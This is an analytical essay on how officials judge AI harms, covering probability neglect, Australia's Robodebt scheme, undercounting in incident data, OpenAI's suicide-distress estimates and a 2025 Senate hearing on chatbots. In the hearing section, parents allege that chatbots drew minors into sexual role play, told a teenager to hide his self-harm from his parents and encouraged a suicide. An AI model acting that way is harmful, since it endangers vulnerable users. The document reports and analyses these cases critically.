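Suppose an official reads two memos that both give a one in 10,000 yearly chance that a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose, and one also describes a patient's last hours. That memo is more frightening, though the probability and outcome are the same. The vivid description improves the official's judgment only if it contains something the official didn't know, such as that the patient could have been saved if the chatbot had told them to call an ambulance.

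In a small study of their own, Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine being in a taxi with a drunk driver, five miles from their destination and with no other transport. Students expected to be more worried than the average student (3.71 against 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5) and more likely to get out and walk. This fits the idea that people's own fear drives their choices and that they underestimate other people's fear. It also fits the simpler explanation that students like to think they are more sensible than their classmates.

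### Why probability has so little effect on fear

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, feelings about risk are "largely insensitive to changes in probability". A likely reason is that people react to a mental picture of the outcome, and the picture doesn't change with the odds. Someone imagining an electric shock imagines the same jolt whether the chance of getting one is 1% or 99%.

Rottenstreich and Hsee tested this in 2001 by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless shock, or to avoid losing $20. The median answers were as follows.

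| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When losing $20 became 99 times as likely, the price rose 18-fold. When the shock became 99 times as likely, the price rose by less than half. If we calculate elasticity as we did earlier, but with probability in place of the number of people harmed, it is ln(18)/ln(99), or about 0.63, for the money and ln(10/7)/ln(99), or about 0.08, for the shock. If an official with the elasticity for the shock learned that a fatal chatbot error was 100 times as likely as they had thought, they would give it only about 1.4 times as much weight.

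The results don't prove that fear caused the difference. People could calculate an answer to the money question, since 99% of $20 is almost $20, but they had to make up a price for avoiding a shock. They may have been less sensitive to the probability of a shock because they had no idea what avoiding one was worth.

The replication record is also discouraging. In a companion experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee had people choose between cash and a kiss from a favorite film star. Most chose the cash when both were certain, but the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated 28 psychology studies and reported in 2018, did not reproduce this reversal. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, so the prices from it are only suggestive evidence from one small study.

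### An experiment with stories about AI

Most of this research concerns hungry children, sick children and electric shocks. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a more direct test, which Tabi Ward led as an honors thesis. In June 2023, the research team used ChatGPT to draft short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. They then edited the stories for consistency. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The team measured concern about AI risks among 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia before and after they read one story.

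Every story raised concern, and the versions with an individual victim raised it slightly more than the statistical versions. The difference was 0.06 on the concern measure, with a standard error of 0.03 (b = −0.06, negative because the statistical version had the higher code). Readers also rated how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 and controllability for almost none.

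One figure caption in the post contradicts this account by describing the stories about identifiable victims as less vivid than the statistical ones. The text, which describes them as more vivid, is probably right. If the individual stories had been less vivid, the mediation result would mean that vividness made people less concerned, which is hard to believe and is the opposite of the team's conclusion. Still, the explanation depends on which stories were more vivid, and only the underlying data can settle that.

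Even if the text is correct, the mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The team randomly assigned which story people read but not how vivid they found it, and readers who were already becoming concerned may have rated their story as more vivid for that reason. The two versions also differed in both whether they identified a victim and how many victims they described, so the experiment can't separate those effects.

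The small increase in concern is compatible with the failed replications. Moche and colleagues also found that identification changed what people felt but not what they would give, and Ward's team didn't measure what anyone would do.

The story readers found most compelling was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. This reaction could be reasonable, because a chemical attack might kill far more people than a biased facial recognition system would harm. But the experiment didn't ask readers how likely the attack was, so we can't tell whether they weighed its severity against its probability or ignored the probability. The team says it takes no position on whether raising concern is good, and adds that a vivid portrayal can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear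 power.

Later work has moved from fixed stories to personalized ones. *The As-If Machine* (2026) is about individually tailored, AI-generated counterfactuals that make distant policy risks feel close.

### Should officials correct their feelings or use them?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, coined the term "probability neglect" for what the shock prices seem to show. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. A government that responds to their fears will spend heavily on some small risks while neglecting larger ones. His remedy is cost-benefit analysis, which requires an agency, before it acts, to estimate the size of a risk and what reducing it would cost and achieve.

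Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the Rokia experiments, worries more about what happens when people feel nothing. He thinks a number means little to people until it evokes some emotion, which is why they can read about mass deaths and do nothing. The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further, arguing that emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people see moral facts about a risk. Someone who is indignant about a screening tool may have noticed that claimants never agreed to it, or that its errors fall mainly on people who can't afford a lawyer. A calculation of total costs and benefits can miss both problems.

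Sunstein's claim that feeling can distort factual estimates has some support. Sad articles raised people's estimates of unrelated dangers, and the letters from 2050 lowered parents' estimates of the chance of a good future. But a lack of emotion doesn't guarantee a proportionate judgment. Toma and Bell's federal officials valued hypothetical programs from plain figures, without any victim's story, and their elasticity was still only 0.33. This suggests that cost-benefit analysis helps mainly by making someone do the multiplication, and less by calming people down.

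That also answers part of the worry about deliberation. A lesson about sympathy gave donors a reason to distrust their feelings about Rokia but no method for valuing millions of hungry people. An official who multiplies wrongful refusals by weeks without income gets the same total whatever they feel. But if the agency counts only lost income because nobody has mentioned that the tool also labels claimants as fraudsters, the analysis will count that harm as zero.

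The best evidence for Slovic's view comes from people who lack normal emotional reactions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game in which two decks paid $100 a card but sometimes brought losses so large that anyone who kept choosing them lost money. Two others paid $50 a card and were safer. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, understood the game and wanted to win, but they kept returning to the risky decks and often went bankrupt. Unlike healthy players, they showed no signs of stress just before drawing from a risky deck.

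Loewenstein and colleagues note, however, that the fearless patients would have won more than the healthy players if the risky decks had paid better on average. Fear helped the healthy players because they had learned it from losses in the same game. Officials seldom get this kind of training. A minister who approves a bad screening tool doesn't lose ten weeks' income, and any dread the minister feels about AI is more likely to come from news stories than from the results of earlier decisions.

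Slovic's argument also implies that adding feeling to a number should make people respond more to what the number means. The experiments provide little evidence of this. Moche and colleagues strengthened feelings without increasing donations, and in the 2019 replication people were as distressed about one sick child as about eight. People may need to feel something to act at all, but these results don't suggest that the feeling grows with the size of the harm.

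Roeser's argument is harder to test with donations, because it is about what people notice rather than how much they give. Indignation plausibly draws attention to an unfairness that a spreadsheet omits, but emotions can also hide unfairness. Participants felt less for children with Russian names, whose lives were worth just as much, and stories about one poor person sometimes made readers less willing to support welfare.

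Careful thought can correct this kind of partiality. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and others in which people decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidized treatment. Liberals and conservatives alike gave less to patients they blamed for their infection when they had to decide while doing another mental task. When participants could concentrate, liberals helped those patients as much as the others. Roeser could reply that reflection engaged the liberals' sympathy, since she doesn't accept a sharp division between emotion and reason. Even so, the liberals' immediate reaction was not a reliable guide to their own values.

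The evidence therefore favors Sunstein's calculation over feelings, even well-meant ones, for deciding how much weight a harm deserves. But Roeser is right that a feeling can reveal a harm nobody had thought to count. An official who is angry that the tool labels claimants as fraudsters can state the objection, find out how many of the 8,000 people it applies to, and check whether the rival tool does the same. If both tools do, the anger is no reason to investigate only the one whose victim was in the newspaper.

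An official can also test for probability neglect. Suppose an adviser puts the chance that a medical chatbot causes a death this year at one in 100. The official decides how much staff time the risk deserves, then decides again as if the chance were one in 10,000. If the amount of time is the same, the official is responding to the thought of a death rather than to its probability. There may be a good reason for that, such as a legal duty to investigate any credible risk of death, but the official should be able to name it.

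## Estimating the size of the harm before hearing any case

Officials sometimes neglect a harm because reports of it never reached them, or because they know about it but would lose something by acting, such as a saving they promised. Neither reason depends on distance or feeling, and a victim's story does little to address either. If an analyst estimates the size of the harm before anyone presents a case, officials can learn about harms that nobody reported and will find it harder to ignore those they would rather leave alone.

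### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented example. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents about it. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI but automated much the same kind of decision as the benefit-screening tool in the earlier examples.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared what welfare recipients said they had earned with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year. But by law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half could appear to have earned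 A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits, and the department would then demand money back.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government expected the budget package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. These figures come from the commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The *Report* and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) together show how much officials knew. Human Services ran the payments, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy.

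| Year | Evidence | Who had it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Social Services, which raised the problem with Human Services | Human Services removed the mention of averaging from its proposal |
| 2014 | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount calculated by hand | Human Services | Work on the scheme sped up |
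| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond when the department contacted them | Human Services | The written brief never went to the department's head |
| 2016–17 | Warnings from a compliance officer | Her managers, then the department's head | The commission found that the head failed to engage with them |
| 2016–17 | Tribunal rulings against averaged debts | Human Services | The department corrected those cases, didn't appeal and kept averaging |
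| 2017 | A consultants' report on the scheme's defects, almost finished | Human Services | The commission concluded that the head decided against receiving it |
| 2018 | Outside lawyers' draft advice that the law didn't permit averaging | Social Services | Nobody finalized it or acted on it |

Some people who could have stopped the scheme never saw this evidence. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said the way the department assessed income wouldn't change. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services withheld its 2014 advice, then gave a false explanation for why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

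The tribunal's rulings were equally hard to find because it didn't publish decisions at that level. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made them public.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that a deputy head of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four people the royal commission had referred, including the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and the head of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

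The evidence was available inside Human Services, but acting on it would have meant giving up savings that the government was counting on and couldn't get without averaging. One official told the royal commission that staff were afraid to deliver bad news.

Distance may have contributed too. The commission found that officials had given little thought to how the scheme would affect welfare recipients, and it criticized politicians for setting taxpayers against them. But the victims became visible from December 2016, when the news was full of people with debts that were plainly wrong. By July 2017 the minister for human services knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. He made some changes to the process but ordered no comprehensive review, and averaging continued for more than two years. It took two court cases to change the government's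 position.

The scheme shows that officials can have both accurate figures and vivid stories and still carry on with it. But it is a single case, famous because it went so badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often cost matters more than distance.

### A true figure that answers the wrong question

During the controversy, the Department of Human Services announced that about 80% of its first letters from late 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured how many debts were wrong, since someone who owed A$200 and got a bill for A$2,000 would have been among the 80%. The department's data showed that by 27 January 2017 the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through it.

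The hand-checked comparison from 2014 was closer to what an official needed, because it tested the method against the right answer. But it didn't give the size or direction of the differences, so a debt that was wrong by one dollar counted the same as one wrong by thousands.

Even the refunds don't show how many people the scheme wrongly charged. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It did this for every debt that relied on averaging, and some of those people may have owed something.

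The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, publication of significant tribunal decisions, a body to audit automated decisions, and written records of the assumptions behind promised savings. Someone reviewing a similar tool can ask for much of this without waiting for a new law. Useful requests include pilot results, draft legal advice, unfinished consultants' reports and any rulings that the agency lost and didn't appeal.

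### How reports disappear

Most AI harms don't leave nearly a million documents behind. An official usually sees a count of incidents, and a case has to get through six steps to be counted. The table shows the percentage of cases that get through each step for two invented harms. In one, a screening tool wrongly refuses 8,000 claimants in a year. In the other, delivery robots hit 40 pedestrians.

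| Step | What has to happen | Wrongful refusals left | Robot collisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The harm occurs | 8,000 | 40 |
| Detection | Someone notices that something went wrong | 4,800 (60%) | 40 (100%) |
| Attribution | Someone connects it to the AI system | 1,200 (25%) | 40 (100%) |
| Recording | Someone writes it down, for example in a complaint | 600 (50%) | 40 (100%) |
| Disclosure | Whoever holds the record lets outsiders see it | 60 (10%) | 32 (80%) |
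| Capture | A journalist, database or regulator picks it up | 30 (50%) | 24 (75%) |
| Scope | The case fits the definition of an incident | 24 (80%) | 24 (100%) |

Both harms end up as 24 incidents, although one affected 200 times as many people. The worst step for the refusals, disclosure, loses nine in ten of them, but the six steps together lose 99.7%.

A change in the disclosure rate can also create a false trend. If the agency started disclosing 20% of its records instead of 10%, the count of refusals would double to 48, even though the tool harmed the same number of people as before.

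An analyst could try to work backward, dividing the count by a guess at the share of cases that get through each step, but the errors in those guesses multiply. If each of the six guesses is 25% too high, the estimate of the harm is too low by a factor of almost four (1.25^6 ≈ 3.8).

It is usually better to check the decisions themselves than to rely on the count of incidents. Suppose the tool refuses 100,000 claims a year. Reviewers choose 500 of these refusals at random, redo them by hand and find that 40 (8%) were wrong. That suggests 8,000 wrongful refusals a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5,600 to 10,400. The official would learn far more from a few weeks of checking files than from the 24 incidents.

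This works only when the file shows whether the decision was right. A chatbot's logs may show that it gave bad advice, but they rarely show whether the user was worse off afterward.

### Which harms survive

The refusals in this example are easy to overlook because they are scattered and hard to connect to a computer. A robot collision is sudden and novel, and a journalist can name the victim. Real databases also seem to overrepresent cases like the collision.

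*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. The most common harm to an individual child was sexualization, with 316 incidents. In one, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Sexual exploitation accounted for another 131 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use for 79. The researchers also had a category for desensitization but put no incidents in it.

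Jiao and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank harms, because public reporting favors acute events that suit a lawsuit or a news story over private harms that build up slowly. Their definition also requires a discrete event or episode that became public, so it can miss a child who sleeps a little worse each month because of a companion chatbot. The numbers therefore don't show that AI sexualizes four times as many children as it makes compulsive users.

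The study can't show how strong this bias is, because it has no independent count of the children harmed. Surveying a random sample of families about each type of harm could provide one.

Counting rules can affect an estimate of harm even more than the choice of cases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of two databases for 2025 cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained, which they counted as four harms.

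The AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries, but their estimated harms totaled between 10,014 and 110,025. The software that estimated the number of harms in each entry gave very large numbers to two general entries, one of them based on OpenAI's own figures for users in distress. Estimates for the same year therefore ranged from four to 110,025, depending on the database and the method.

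Companies often know more than journalists do but seldom volunteer it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the involved companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each incident. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Companies must warn investors about important risks in these filings, so the researchers also checked whether the company involved in each incident had mentioned that type of risk. For half the incidents, it never had. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news or democracy. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk behind Google's chatbot telling a student to die, but not the type behind changes to Google's search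 algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

The result depends partly on how narrowly the researchers defined a type of risk. With broader categories, the share that companies never mentioned fell from 50% to 42%, and it was still 26% when the researchers counted any mention of harm from AI. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so leaving a harm out of these filings is not evidence that it is small.

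### What reporting laws supply

Laws that force companies to report incidents mainly help with disclosure, and so far they cover little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Both cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but neither requires incident reports to be made public. A wrongful refusal of benefits, a voice scam or a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot would normally fall outside them.

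The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

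The biggest omission from these laws is a count of how many people use each system. Regulators receive reports of individual incidents, but even if they received every one, they couldn't tell whether a doubling in reports meant that a system had become more dangerous or just more popular. The AI Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but it doesn't specify how they should analyze the data. The FTC's order to chatbot companies is more useful here because it requires them to report monthly users by age group.

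Even an accurate user count can be the wrong denominator. The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app that made the images. To estimate the risk to girls like them, an analyst would need to know how many children go to school with someone who uses such an app.

Insurers have their own reasons to want better data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, an industry database that includes policyholders' private data, and a voluntary, anonymized reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. These measures would add many cases that never reach the news, but they would still miss people who don't realize that an AI system harmed them.

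### What OpenAI's figure counts

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent is more useful than a count of incidents, because it comes with a denominator. It still isn't the number of people ChatGPT harms, since many of them may have been in distress already, and ChatGPT may have helped some and made others worse. To find its net effect on the number of people in distress, we need a comparison:

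net effect = users × (rate with the chatbot − rate for the same people without it)

If 0.14% of these users would have been in the same state that week without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT would account for the remaining 0.01%, or 80,000 people. If the rate without it would have been 0.16%, ChatGPT would have reduced the number by 80,000. A difference of 0.02 percentage points in that rate changes a large harm into a large benefit, so the measurement problems OpenAI warned about matter a great deal.

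A net benefit could also hide serious harm. If ChatGPT helped 100,000 people and left 20,000 worse off, a regulator would still want to know about the 20,000.

A national survey of suicidal thoughts can't easily supply the missing rate. Surveys often cover the past year rather than the past week, and people may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell an interviewer. ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population in age and country, and distressed people may be especially likely to use it.

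OpenAI could get a cleaner comparison by releasing a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of the safeguard, though not of the chatbot as a whole. The comparison should include later outcomes, such as emergency treatment, because someone already in distress can get much worse without changing the 0.15% figure.

### Why a test failure rate can't be multiplied in

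OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesired answers in test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying that rate by the number of people in distress may not give a reliable count of how many of them received such answers.

Mengesha and colleagues did something similar for the United States. They assumed that the 0.15% applied to all the main chatbots, and estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on the test results, they assumed that chatbots answered badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They concluded, with medium confidence, that chatbots had become safer per conversation even though the total number of failures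 had grown.

But OpenAI's tests used deliberately challenging conversations. Suppose only one real conversation in 20 is as hard as the tests, and the chatbot fails in 60% of those but in just 2% of the others. Its overall failure rate would be 4.9% (0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2%). The 4 million conversations in 2024 would then contain 196,000 bad responses, compared with 2.4 million if the 60% rate applied to all of them.

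Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge their simplifying assumptions, and argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when they compare two years. But this bias may not be constant. Suppose a new model fails in only 8% of the hard conversations but still fails in 2% of the easier ones. The overall failure rate falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. If the number of conversations also triples, total failures rise by about 40%. An analyst who relied on the test results alone would conclude that they had fallen by 60%.

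To get a usable failure rate, OpenAI would have to check a random sample of real conversations while protecting users' privacy. Even that rate wouldn't measure injuries, since some people will ignore a bad answer.

The 2025 figures are also out of date, because OpenAI has since released newer models. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues could find no equivalent figure for Google's Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. More is known about exposure. In an October 2025 survey they cite, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. That gives a better denominator for this kind of use than the total number of ChatGPT users, but it doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

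### The sheet to fill in first

Before the official hears from a claimant or a bereaved parent, the analyst should put the estimate on one page and date it. Anyone can check later whether a witness changed the estimate and whether there was a good reason. The page should include a range, a denominator, a comparison and a list of people missing from the data. It might look like this for the invented benefits tool and for ChatGPT.

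| | Benefits tool | ChatGPT and suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 5,600 to 10,400 wrongful refusals a year, from a random check of 500 files | Unknown. About 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in 2025, but this doesn't show how many ChatGPT made worse |
| Denominator | 2 million claimants a year, of whom the tool refuses 100,000 | About 800 million weekly users in October 2025; the number of teenagers is needed |
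| Comparison | Wrongful refusals by caseworkers handling the same claims | The same people without ChatGPT, or similar users with a new safeguard |
| Missing groups | People who gave up before the tool reached a decision | People who hid their distress or used another chatbot |

This sheet should name the source for each end of the range and note what that source would lose if the number were higher. An incident count can serve as the low end only if the reports correctly attribute the harm to the AI system. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That is a sensible rule for this sheet too, provided nobody treats "unknown" as zero, since a harm of unknown size may be the one that most needs investigating.

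Comparing the tool with caseworkers can change the benefits estimate a great deal. If caseworkers would have wrongly refused 6,000 of the same claimants, the tool added about 2,000 wrongful refusals, not 8,000. All 8,000 people still need their money, but the official deciding whether to withdraw the tool needs the smaller number.

Finding groups missing from the files requires a separate search, because a larger sample of the same files won't include them. Robodebt's letters went to the addresses on file, which were sometimes years old, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. An analyst who studied only the replies to those letters would have learned nothing about the people who never received a letter.

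## Taking testimony from people who suffered or saw the harm

Once the analyst has dated the estimate, the official can start hearing witnesses. A witness can explain how a harm unfolded and what it did to a family, which a count of wrongful refusals leaves out. But one person's experience reveals little about how many others went through the same thing. A 2025 US Senate hearing on chatbots is a useful case because the witnesses brought unusually good records and every committee member supported the bill that followed.

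### The hearing of September 16, 2025

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard five witnesses under oath in a little over an hour and a half. The accounts below come from the committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Three of the witnesses were parents who had already sued the company behind the chatbot, and their claims about it are allegations.

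| Witness | Account | Supporting material | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Doe, a mother from Texas | Within months of downloading Character.AI, her son had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. He was now in residential treatment | Screenshots of his chats | Whether he would have become ill without the app |
| Megan Garcia, a mother from Florida | Chatbots on Character.AI drew her son Sewell, 14, into sexual role play and posed as a licensed therapist before he died by suicide | Messages attached to her written statement | What else he wrote in his last minutes, which the company called a trade secret |
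| Matthew Raine, a father from California | ChatGPT began as a homework helper for his son Adam, 16, and ended by encouraging his suicide | Months of chat logs | How much ChatGPT contributed to his death |
| Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's nonprofit | Chatbots from Meta and others encouraged harmful behavior when testers posed as teenagers | Tests run with Stanford Medicine | How often real teenagers get such replies |
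| Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association | Chatbots exploit teenagers' sensitivity to social feedback and take time from human relationships | Research on adolescent development | The long-term effects of AI, on which he asked for more research |

The chat logs were the strongest evidence. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, displayed messages in which a chatbot character told Doe's son that it had hurt itself, and later advised him not to tell his parents about his own injuries. Doe testified that the boy had never harmed himself before and that his first injuries came at the time of those messages. The logs are better evidence than a parent's memory that things got worse around then, because anyone reading them can see who raised the subject first, but they don't prove that the chatbot caused the injuries.

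A summary of a log is less reliable than the log itself. Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam did. That total presumably includes replies urging Adam to get help, since Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that Raine's written testimony described ChatGPT referring him to a suicide hotline a number of times. To judge what ChatGPT did, someone would have to sort the mentions into those that encouraged suicide, those that directed Adam to help and those that did neither.

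Hawley also showed leaked guidelines from Meta that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. None of the three families' cases involved Meta. Hawley acknowledged that Meta was a different company but said the policy was the same, and asked both mothers to confirm that this had happened to their sons. Although the guidelines are good evidence of what Meta permitted, they don't show what Character.AI's developers intended.

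Hawley said he had invited the companies and had asked Mark Zuckerberg directly, but none sent anyone, so the senators heard the companies' positions only from their critics. According to the mothers, Character.AI's maker had argued that the Constitution's free speech protection covered its chatbot's messages, and that a contract capped its liability to Doe's family at $100. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out an unnamed Meta spokesman's reply to press reports of sexual chats with minors, which dismissed the reported use as "hypothetical". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published an article on teenage safety that morning, and Hawley cited it as a promise nobody should trust.

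OpenAI later denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. A senator who relied only on the hearing would not have known about OpenAI's defense or Character.AI's change.

Nobody at the hearing estimated how many children chatbots had harmed. Hawley spoke of millions of Americans, and Garcia said that cases like her son's were not rare, but neither gave a source. OpenAI's figures on users in distress did not come out until the following month. Senators instead heard figures about use, which changed as people repeated them. Torney first said that three in four teens were using AI companions, which are chatbots made to act as a friend or partner. When Senator Dick Durbin asked him to repeat the figure, it became three in four children who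 "have used" them. That wording doesn't separate children who tried a companion once from those who use one every night, and it includes children too young to be teens. Torney also said that 37% of parents knew their children used AI, but that figure was about AI in general. Senator Katie Britt then combined the two figures, as if 37% of parents knew their children used companions.

### From the hearing to the GUARD Act

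Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from his office, lists the main provisions. The bill would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, and would require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others.

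The full Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Raine and Garcia were in the room, according to the National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026). On May 11 the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, which makes it available for a vote by the full Senate. That is the latest step recorded in wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*, an unofficial tracker. A House version was also introduced on April 30 and went to two committees, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*.

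Other bills are competing with the GUARD Act. In August another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a coming clash with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless". *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that by mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures, which may or may not include the GUARD Act, to the annual defense bill.

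We can't be sure that the parents' testimony produced the unanimous vote. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* describes the vote as "fueled" by the families' stories. At the hearing, Durbin had offered a similar explanation for an earlier unanimous vote on children's online safety. When families testified, he said, "what was an issue far away came close to home". His account fits the distance theory, and he was there. But people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and politicians have good reasons to credit grieving parents rather than, say, opinion polls.

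The voting record doesn't show whether the families' testimony changed any votes. The transcript lists seven senators as present at the hearing, so 15 of the 22 who backed the bill apparently weren't there, yet they voted the same way as those who were. They may have heard the families elsewhere, since the parents spent months telling their stories in public. Or they may have needed no persuading. The Senate had already passed a broader bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, by 91 votes to 3, though it then stalled in the House. State legislators had also introduced chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

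The families' testimony became part of the case for the bill. According to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, Hawley shared their accounts with the committee before the vote and called the bill the Senate's response to such cases. To learn how much the accounts affected the vote, a researcher would need similar bills that reached a vote without such testimony, or at least a record of where each senator stood before hearing it.

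A unanimous vote also doesn't show that the committee chose the right remedy. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that privacy and civil liberties groups object to the bill's language as too broad. The witnesses wanted different things. Raine told the senators that he wouldn't want a 20-year-old spoken to the way ChatGPT spoke to his son. The bill would ban companions for minors, but a 20-year-old would only get a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

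### When a story and a statistic disagree

Unlike the vote, an experiment can test whether a personal account changes an official's judgment. *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 elected officials in Chile.

In the first, officials read about Jorge, a patient at a local public hospital. Half read that the staff had treated him badly and that he would never go back, but that only about 1% of users complained. The other half read that his care had been excellent, but that about 20% of users complained. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who read the good story rated the hospital's service 6.8 on average, despite the higher complaint rate, while those who read the bad story rated it 4.3.

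Cruz gave the same texts to 1,325 Chilean citizens and found a similar pattern. After reading the bad story, officials were slightly harsher (4.3) than the public (4.8) and citizens with higher education (5.0). Holding office and regularly receiving official reports did not seem to make people less swayed by Jorge's story.

Cruz concludes that the officials ignored the statistic. That goes too far, because the story and the statistic always changed together. The gap between the two groups is

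gap = effect of the story − effect of the statistic = 2.5 points

The 2.5-point gap could have come entirely from the story, or the story could have had a 4-point effect that the statistic reduced by 1.5 points. Telling these apart would take four versions, pairing each story with each complaint rate. Cruz acknowledges the problem and explains that he had too few officials to divide them further. He also had no control group, so the experiment doesn't show how far either text moved officials from what they already thought. The story always came first, which could have increased its effect.

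Some officials may have had a decent reason to discount the figure. It came from the hospital and, like the FTC's tally for ChatGPT, counted only people who complained. An official who knew Chile's health service might also have found 20% unremarkable, since surveys that Cruz cites put dissatisfaction with municipal care at around 17%. But by that standard 1% should have looked excellent, and the officials who read that figure still gave the hospital 4.3. The story clearly affected their ratings more than the statistic did, though the statistic still had some effect.

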